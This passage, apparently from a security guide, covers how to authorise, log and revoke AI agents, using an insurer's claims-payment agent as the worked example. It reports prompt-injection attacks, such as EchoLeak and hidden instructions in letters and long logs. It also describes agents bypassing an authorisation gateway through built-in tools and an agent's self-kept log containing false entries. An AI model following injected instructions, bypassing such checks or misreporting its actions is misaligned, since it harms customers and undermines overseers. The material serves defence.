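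2. **Check the agent.** The enforcement point verifies the agent's certificate and its token, including the token's scope and audience.
3. **Check the user.** It looks up whether the person behind the request may take this action.
4. **Check the tool.** The agent may call only the tools on its list.
5. **Check the arguments.** It rejects missing or unknown fields and compares the others with limits and lists, such as a maximum payment or known accounts.
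6. **Check the context.** It considers what else has happened, such as earlier payments on the same claim or an unusual number of calls in the last minute.
7. **Decide.** It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. If it can't reach its rules, it refuses.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents one such system, the Open Agent Passport (OAP). Each agent has a signed "passport" that lists its permitted actions and limits, such as $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a day. OAP refuses a call if the passport has expired or if no policy covers the action. It doesn't use a model to decide, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer. The specification includes a way to ask a person, but the reference version doesn't implement it yet.

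OAP usually runs as a hook, which is code that the agent's software calls before using a tool. Anyone who takes over that software can skip the hook. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) therefore puts the checks in a gateway on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials to read or change the rules there.

A gateway on a separate machine helps only if every sensitive call passes through it. When Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools for files, web access and shell commands, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala suggests scanning the agent's settings for overlapping tools, putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, or keeping all credentials on the gateway. The last is the strongest, because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials to use.

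An enforcement point can check only tool calls. In EchoLeak, the data left when a program displayed Copilot's answer, so a check on tool calls would probably have missed the leak. A company should also stop the program that displays an agent's answers from loading images from outside addresses.

### Roles, attributes and tasks

The rules can depend on who is calling, on the details of the call, or on the task:

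| Type of rule | What it checks | Example at the insurer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | The role of the user or agent | The claims agent may order payments, and the letter-writing agent may not | It treats a payment of €10 and one of €10,000 the same way |
| Attribute-based | Details of the call and the situation | Payments up to €1,000, to the account on file | Each detail has to come from a source that the agent can't change |
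| Per-task | Whether this task needs the call | For claim 20931, payment to that claim's customer only, before 18:00 today | Someone has to set the permissions before the agent reads untrusted text |

Role-based rules are the easiest to write and audit, and they stop an agent from using tools it never needs. They do little against an injected instruction to use a permitted tool. Kodathala's gateway combines role-based rules with attribute-based ones. It checks the role, then the arguments, then how often the caller has used the tool.

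Per-task rules limit the harm from an injection the most. If the agent may pay only the customer whose claim it is handling, one customer's letter can't redirect another customer's money. Such rules suit the insurer because every claim needs the same few permissions, and software can fill in the claim number from the handler's assignment. They are harder to write for a general assistant. A user who asks an agent to "deal with my inbox" hasn't said which actions that involves, and the agent finds out by reading emails that an attacker may have written.

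Some research systems try to produce the rules automatically. Kodathala describes CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program so that untrusted data can't change which steps the agent takes. According to Uchibeke, AgentGuardian learns its rules from records of earlier runs. Learned rules can adapt to new kinds of attack, but they lack the guarantees of fixed ones. The insurer writes its rules by hand because it needs only a few and an auditor must be able to read them.

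### When to ask a person

Uchibeke cites NVIDIA's security guidance that the user should give fresh confirmation before each dangerous action. This doesn't work at the insurer's volume. If all 5,000 claims in a day led to a payment and a handler spent 30 seconds on each, the approvals would take about 42 hours. Handlers would soon stop reading the requests, as people do with consent screens.

Saved approvals can also expose credentials. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports on an investigation of Claude Code, a coding agent that lets developers approve a command and choose "don't ask again". These saved approvals exposed 2,539 different passwords, keys and other secrets in 1,994 public code repositories. Probably few of the developers realised that saving a lasting approval with one click could also lead to publishing a credential.

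A company should therefore ask a person to approve only calls that are rare and where a mistake would do serious harm. The request should show the exact amount and account taken from the call, along with anything unusual about them. It shouldn't rely on the model's explanation, because an injected instruction may have influenced that too. The approval should cover only that call, so the agent has to ask again if it changes the amount or the account.

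### What the tests of OAP and aiAuthZ found

Uchibeke and Kodathala both tested their own systems. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops and runs the OAP software.

OAP's main test was a public game in which players tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. The policy was permissive at the first level and strict at the fifth, which had a $5,000 prize. Kodathala ran several smaller tests. Some used attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which 20 researchers interacted with agents that had email, files and shell access. Another used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection.

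| Test | Comparison | Result with the system | Legitimate calls wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAP: banking game | 588 of 788 attempts succeeded under the permissive policy | None of 879 succeeded under the strict policy | Not measured |
| aiAuthZ: eight attacks on 15 models | Fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks | It blocked every dangerous call | Not measured |
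| aiAuthZ: nine case studies | A simplified version of OAP blocked four, and one of AIP blocked none | It blocked all nine | Not measured |
| aiAuthZ: AgentDojo banking tasks, two models | No attack succeeded without a defence | No attack succeeded, and it blocked seven calls that served the attacker | One first-time payment |
| aiAuthZ: an instruction hidden in a long log, five models | The models tried to follow it in 12 of 20 cases | It blocked all 12 | Not measured |

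The OAP result is less impressive than it looks. Uchibeke describes the strict policy in one place as permitting no types of action, with a limit of $0, and elsewhere as permitting transfers to approved recipients within a limit. Under the first description, OAP would also have refused an honest customer's payment. Players also chose their own level, and the test covered only banking. The test does show that the model alone was a weak defence, since the model declined to order a transfer in only about a quarter of first-level attempts.

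Blocking was also close to automatic in the test of 15 models, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the agent's owner and the test treated the caller as somebody else. Kodathala acknowledges this and points out that the outcome no longer depends on the choice of model, which otherwise matters a lot. Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four. Each model faced each attack five times, and a single dangerous call counted as a failure.

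Kodathala also ran a content classifier, a model that flags harmful text, on the same eight attacks. It flagged only four, because the attacks were unauthorised actions that looked like ordinary requests. A company can still use a classifier as an extra layer, but this result is a good reason not to rely on one to authorise payments.

The comparison with OAP and AIP, Prakash's proposed protocol for agent identity, needs some care because Kodathala rebuilt simplified versions of their rules instead of running the original software, and because AIP isn't meant to check arguments by itself. The simplified OAP missed five cases of someone pretending to be the agent's owner. The gateway caught these because each user signs every message with a secret key, and each tool call must refer to the latest verified message.

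These signatures wouldn't protect against an instruction hidden in a customer's letter, because the real claims handler assigned the work. Kodathala notes that only the rules on arguments and call rates limit this kind of injection.

The AgentDojo test is closer to the insurer's problem. Its main rule was a list of known payees. No attack succeeded even without a defence, so the gateway couldn't lower the attack success rate, but it blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including two password changes. It also refused one legitimate payment to a new payee, which cut the share of completed tasks from 100% to 80%. One refusal could have that effect only if there were about five tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how often such a rule would go wrong in practice. Another defence, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. With spotlighting,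 two of 20 attacks succeeded on one of the models.

In the test with the long log, one model refused the hidden instruction in a text of about 500 tokens but tried to follow it at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. A safety test with short prompts could therefore be misleading for any agent that reads long documents, such as the insurer's agent, which reads long medical files.

Neither system adds a noticeable delay. OAP took a median of 53 milliseconds per check as a cloud service, excluding network time between the service and the agent. It took 174 milliseconds on a local machine, because each check started a separate Python program. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, but calling a gateway on another machine would add network time. Even 174 milliseconds is short compared with the roughly 34 seconds of model time the insurer needs for a claim.

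Both systems can miss a series of calls that are harmless one at a time, such as three €900 payments that each pass a €1,000 limit. Uchibeke's draft of the next OAP version keeps running totals to catch this. Kodathala's gateway doesn't add up the amounts, but it slows such an attack by limiting how often an agent may use a tool.

### Keeping secrets away from the model

A model can repeat anything in its prompt, so an injected instruction can ask it for a password as easily as for a diagnosis. The safest arrangement is for the model never to receive the password. A credential broker makes this possible:

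1. The agent writes a placeholder, such as `BANK_KEY`, where the credential should go.
2. The enforcement point checks the call and allows it.
3. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real credential and sends the call to the service.
4. The broker removes the credential from the reply, in case the service repeats it in an error message, and passes the rest to the agent.

The broker should send each credential only to one fixed address. Otherwise an injected instruction could make the agent send the placeholder `BANK_KEY` to the attacker's server, and the broker would fill in the real key. The broker also holds every secret in one place, so it needs at least as much protection as the agent.

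Companies often leave credentials in files instead. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services on the public code site GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before. It also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP settings files, of which 2,117 were confirmed to work. Popular MCP setup guides often tell users to put their keys in these files.

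Leaked credentials can also keep working for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public repositories, collected up to August 2025. In July 2026, 543,699 of the credentials in them still worked, and half of these had been public for more than 784 days. GitHub blocks many secrets when a developer tries to publish them, but 51.8% of the working credentials were of kinds it doesn't block by default. These include keys for Google's Gemini models, because they look the same as map keys that developers publish on purpose. Truffle Security sells scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, but it tested each credential with the service that issued it.

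Attackers now use agents to find these credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used a tool called ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a GitGuardian-sponsored article, reports that in one case an agent began copying data from a company's key store five minutes after it started searching. When some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, the agent corrected them by itself in about 28 seconds.

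At that speed, a thief can still do a lot of damage with a credential that expires after an hour, though it is much better than one that works for years. It helps more to tie the credential to a private key, as the insurer does with its access tokens, and to keep it out of places where people look for secrets. The insurer removes credentials from prompts, settings files and the agent's disk image, and filters them out of logs before saving them. It then passes a harmless test credential through the system and searches all of these places for it.

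### Three payment calls at the insurer

The insurer runs its enforcement point and broker on its own hardware, in front of the payment service. The cloud operator can't switch them off there, and the agent can reach the payment service only through them. The credential for the insurer's bank stays in the broker. The login service now also puts the claim number in each payment token, which gives the insurer a per-task rule. The policy reads:

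```
REFUSE a payment order IF
    the agent's certificate or token is invalid
    OR the claim number differs from the one in the token
    OR the handler may not decide this type of claim
    OR a field is missing or unknown
    OR the account differs from the one in the customer's record

ASK the claims handler IF
    all payments on this claim would exceed €1,000 in total
    OR all automatic payments to this customer would exceed
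       €2,500 in 30 days

OTHERWISE
    allow the order and add the bank credential
```

On 1 December, the agent orders these three payments for handler 417:

| Check | Claim 20931 | Claim 20977 | Claim 21005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €340 | €1,400 | €620 |
| Certificate, token and handler | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Claim number | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Account | On file | On file | Not on file |
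| Earlier payments on this claim | None | None | None |
| Decision | Allow | Ask the handler | Refuse and alert the fraud team |

The broker adds the bank credential to the first order and sends it. For the second order, the handler sees the amount, the account and the customer's documents, and approves the payment. The agent couldn't have avoided this approval by splitting the sum into two payments of €700, because the second payment would have brought the claim's total to €1,400.

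The third order uses an account number from a letter in which the customer says she has changed banks. The enforcement point refers the order to the fraud team rather than the handler, because a convincing letter could fool a person as well as the agent. The team phones the customer on the number in her record and confirms that the letter is genuine. It then updates the account, and the agent's next order goes through two days late. The insurer accepts delays like this because an attacker could have written the same letter. It also gives the agent no tool for changing an account on file, since the agent could otherwise change the record and then pass the check.

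The insurer keeps the account field in the agent's request, even though the payment service could look up the account itself, because a mismatch is a useful warning of fraud.

If a letter persuaded the agent to pay an invented €800 bill into the customer's own account, none of these rules would stop the payment, because every field in the order would be correct. The insurer therefore has its handlers review a random 2% of automatic payments, which comes to at most 100 a day.

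## Recording what agents do and withdrawing access

A claims handler who reviews one of the agent's automatic payments has to find out who ordered it, on whose authority, and which rule allowed it. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the insurer also has to stop the agent quickly. Many companies would struggle even to trace the payment. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents can act without a person's approval at 70% of organisations, while only 49% can audit everything their agents do.

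### What one log entry should hold

The insurer's enforcement point writes an entry for every tool call, including those it refuses. This is the entry for the €1,400 payment on claim 20977:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | 1 December 2026, 10:43:31 UTC; request 7f20… | Which entries in other systems' logs belong to this call |
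| Agent | `spiffe://insurer.example/claims/payment-agent` | Which program made the call |
| User | Handler 417 | Whose authority the agent used |
| Software version | Agent image 7ad2…, prompt version 14, model server image e58b… | Whether the trouble began with an update |
| Attestation result | Both machines passed; numbers of the two results | Whether the machines really ran that software |
| Tool and arguments | Payment order, version 2; €1,400 to the account on file | How much money went where |
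| Decision | Ask, because the claim's total exceeds €1,000; handler 417 approved at 10:43:30 | Which rule applied, and who approved the exception |
| Outcome | Paid, with the bank's reference number | Whether the money left |

According to a summary by API Evangelist, the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires most of these fields, including the attestation or risk state behind each decision. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log with only those fields could contain the same entry for a €14 payment as for a €1,400 one.

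The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, starting in December 2027 for uses on its high-risk list. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

The agent shouldn't be the only one keeping records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's system, the agent and the service each keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. In one of its examples, a user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through the agents of a booking agency and an airline, and the user gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user can't tell whose agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

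### What signed and chained records prove

In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before. If an administrator changes €1,400 to €140 in entry 500, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. The administrator could also recompute every later hash, so someone outside has to hold a recent one, as Kodathala acknowledges for aiAuthZ's own log. The insurer sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, so at most an hour of entries could be rewritten unnoticed. A signature proves which key signed an entry, but a thief with the key can sign false entries.

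Neither method shows that the log is complete. Zhao cites an experiment in which an agent's software kept a log about itself that contained 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain on the log flagged none of them, because it protected whatever the software had written. A log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

Zhao also works through an invented case in which an agent's signed log passes verification but lists three outside emails, while the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged path, or the log may have dropped the entry. Because a person may also have used the same account, the gateway's independent record can't show who sent the fourth email unless each agent has a separate identity.

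The insurer compares its payment log with the bank's statement every night. If the statement shows a payment that isn't in the log, something bypassed the enforcement point. If the log has an entry with no matching payment, the order failed or the entry is false. This works because every payment has to go through the bank. Reading a file leaves no such trace outside the database, so the insurer relies on the database's own log, which the agent can't change.

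Even a complete log can't show what the model intended. If the agent pays an invented €800 bill, the entry looks the same whether a hidden instruction steered the model or the model misread the letter. The model's written reasoning may offer a clue, but the letter could have influenced that too. Similarly, the log shows that handler 417 approved the €1,400, but not whether the handler read the documents first. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying an agent's intent among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes.

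### Keeping records without recreating the leak

An investigator needs to read a letter and the model's answer to find out whether the letter contained a hidden instruction. But a log of every prompt and answer would put the diagnoses that the TEE protects into a file that people can open. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log can contain the full task, the model's intermediate reasoning, personal data and details from access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. If the insurer logged only amounts and times, a thief would learn little from the log, but the insurer's fraud team couldn't use it to spot the same suspicious sentence in letters from 20 customers.

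Confidential VMs make good logs more important. Investigators can ask the operator of an ordinary machine for a copy of its memory, but a copy from a confidential VM is encrypted, and the original disappears when the machine stops.

| Method | What it protects against | Cost to an investigation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt sensitive fields | Theft of the log | Nobody can search these fields without the key | Anyone who gets the key can read everything |
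| Redact before saving | Theft, and curious staff | The removed text is gone for good | Filters miss details in free text |
| Store a hash in place of the text | The same | It can confirm that a document is the right one, but only if the original still exists | Short values are easy to guess |
| Split access between two people | Misuse by one person | Both have to be available | They may approve requests out of habit |

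*Agent Audit Trail*, an individual proposal to the IETF, describes a log format that hashes inputs and outputs to keep them private. Hashing can hide the contents of a long letter, but not the amount of a payment of up to €1,000. There are only 100,000 such amounts in whole cents, and someone who steals the log could hash them all in about a second to find the match. Including a secret key in the hash prevents this.

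Chained logs also conflict with people's right to have their data deleted, because removing an entry breaks the chain. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the sensitive contents of each entry. To erase one person's data, it clears the encrypted part and keeps the row, so the chain still passes verification.

The insurer combines these methods. Its security team can read all the fields in the sample entry. For medical letters, the log holds only a reference and a keyed hash, because the letters are already in the document system. The log holds the model's full answers because they exist nowhere else, and the insurer encrypts them with a separate key for each claim. A security officer and the data protection officer must both approve before anyone gets that key. The insurer deletes the key after a year, which makes the answers unreadable, even in backups, as long as no copy of the key survives.

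### Withdrawing access from the outside in

The order of the steps matters. If a company starts by replacing a password, the software that distributes credentials may simply give the agent the new one. It's better to start with whatever stops the agent's actions soonest:

1. **Disable the agent.** The enforcement point refuses all its calls from then on.
2. **Cancel its refresh tokens.** A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens without another login. The insurer's agent has none, so the login service refuses its token exchanges instead.
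3. **Wait out or reject its access tokens.** A service that only checks a token's signature and expiry time can't know that the issuer has cancelled it. The service could ask the login service about every call, but this slows each call and stops all work when the login service is down.
4. **Rotate its secrets.** Passwords and API keys often have no expiry date, so the company has to replace every one that the agent could have used or read.
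5. **Withdraw the software.** The insurer deletes the agent's identity record and removes any compromised image from the key policy. It also stops the machine, since a running program keeps the keys it already has.

An agent may also have accounts with other companies' services. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard that identity providers use to create, change and deactivate accounts in other applications. Companies can use the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals standard to warn each other about changes to a session, such as its cancellation (CAEP messages), and problems with an account, such as a stolen password (RISC messages).

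Delays can arise at several points. An identity provider may send SCIM changes in batches, minutes or more apart. The application may then deactivate the account but keep accepting tokens it has issued. A shared signal can arrive within seconds, but only at services that subscribe. According to API Evangelist, the IETF draft leaves subscribing optional, though participants must stop using cached tokens once they learn of a revocation. A company should therefore ask every supplier whether deactivating an account also ends its open sessions, and how long that takes.

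### How much a stolen token allows

Suppose a thief steals a token just after the login service issues it and makes five calls a second until it expires. A token valid for one hour allows 5 × 3,600 = 18,000 calls, and one valid for five minutes allows 5 × 300 = 1,500. The price of the shorter lifetime is more frequent renewal:

| Token lifetime | Calls by a thief | Renewals per agent per day | Renewals for 10,000 agents |
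|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 18,000 | 24 | 2.8 a second |
| Five minutes | 1,500 | 288 | 33 a second |
| One minute | 300 | 1,440 | 167 a second |

A login service can probably handle 33 renewals a second, or twice that if agents renew tokens halfway through their lifetime. As with SPIRE's certificates, a shorter lifetime leaves less time to repair an outage, and agents with five-minute tokens may stop working two and a half minutes into one. The insurer's agent already gets new tokens for each claim, so five-minute tokens add no renewals there.

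The sum assumes that the thief can't renew the token and that each call does limited harm. Neither assumption held in the best-documented theft of an agent's tokens.

### The Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, most importantly their Salesforce accounts, which store sales and support records. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it, then got into Drift's AWS cloud environment and took the tokens.

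Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, published Google's findings on the thefts that followed. One of the victims, Cloudflare (2025), reconstructed the attack on its own Salesforce account. Together with Salesloft's notices, these reports give this timeline:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | The attacker begins copying data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
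| 9 August | The attacker uses tokens for Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 12 August | The attacker first logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | The attacker copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
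| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables its Drift account and revokes the client ID and secrets |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens; it revokes them in response |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* says the campaign affected more than 700 organisations. Google was more cautious. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Google's Larsen as saying that over 700 were "potentially impacted". Another Google analyst says in the same article that the campaign reached so many because a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

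The attacker mainly wanted more credentials, and searched the stolen text for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen support cases and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Faster revocation alone would have done little to protect Cloudflare, because the attacker had finished three days before anyone revoked a token. The attacker could still log in five days after the first login, but even a token that expired after five minutes would have lasted long enough for the final export. A limit on bulk exports might have stopped that export. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own network addresses might also have stopped it, because the attacker used rented cloud machines and the anonymity network Tor. Salesloft later published a list of Drift's addresses and told customers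 to investigate successful logins from any others.

The revocation on 20 August was also incomplete. Salesloft could cancel OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke the keys themselves at each service. The email tokens still worked for about another week. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft asked customers in its 20 August notice to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't tell them that anyone had stolen tokens. Customers who read the notice had little reason to search their logs or replace the passwords in their support cases.

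Salesforce went further and disabled every Salesloft integration as a precaution. According to Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations Except Drift Following Hacks*, Salesforce restored all of them except Drift on 7 September. Until then, Salesloft's customers couldn't synchronise their sales records, even if they had never used Drift.

Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft because deleting the export job didn't delete all the logs. This is a good reason to store an agent's logs where its own credentials can't change them.

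### Who can switch an agent off in 2026

A year later, two in three companies in one survey still couldn't cut off an agent in a single step. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on the NewCore survey of 214 leaders, which the survey platform Gather ran in November 2026. At most of the companies, agents could log in with the credentials of the person they worked for, so blocking an agent's access could also lock out an employee.

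Companies that named an owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a one-step off switch. Zorz notes that the survey can't show which came first. Companies that manage their agents carefully may do both. Most of the leaders surest of their controls were confident they could list every agent in their company, but six in ten of these had found an unapproved or unknown agent in the past year. The answers about off switches may also be too optimistic, because the leaders were describing their own controls and the survey didn't test them.

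### A withdrawal drill

The insurer says that no service will accept a request from its claims agent more than ten minutes after an alert. Following Zhao's advice, it decides exactly what to test, which records to use and how to judge them before looking at any results. A single request accepted after the ten minutes would disprove the statement. Supporting it requires complete logs from every service the agent can reach. If a log is missing and the others show no such request, the test is inconclusive.

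The engineers use a copy of the agent with its own identifier and invented customers, so real claims continue. The drill goes like this:

1. They list every service the agent can reach, and compare the list with the network records of the agent's machine.
2. A test program on that machine sends each service a harmless request every second, reusing old tokens and open connections as an attacker would.
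3. They raise an alert at a time the staff on duty don't know in advance. The engineer on duty has only the written instructions.
4. They take the time of the last accepted request from each service's own log.
5. They restore the agent, and time that as well.

| Test | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody orders the stop | 4 minutes after the alert | 6 minutes 10 seconds |
| Last payment order accepted | 10 seconds after the stop order | 3 seconds |
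| Last new token issued | 10 seconds after the stop order | 5 seconds |
| Last use of an old token at the claims database | 5 minutes 10 seconds after the stop order | 4 minutes 41 seconds |
| Last document fetched over an open connection | 5 minutes 10 seconds after the stop order | Still working after 70 minutes |

The insurer failed its own test twice. The engineer on duty waited for the head of claims, who was in a meeting, because the instructions didn't allow the deputy to decide. Even without the document system's fault, the last accepted request would have come 10 minutes and 51 seconds after the alert. The insurer now lets the engineer on duty stop the agent alone and tell the head of claims afterwards, because a mistaken stop only delays some claims.

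The document system checked the agent's certificate only when the connection opened, so deleting the identity record and letting the certificate expire had no effect. The engineers change the system to require a valid token for every document and to close each connection when the certificate expires. In a second drill, the last accepted request comes 6 minutes and 45 seconds after the alert. The insurer repeats the drill whenever the agent gets a new tool, because the tool can add a service that somebody forgets to cut off.
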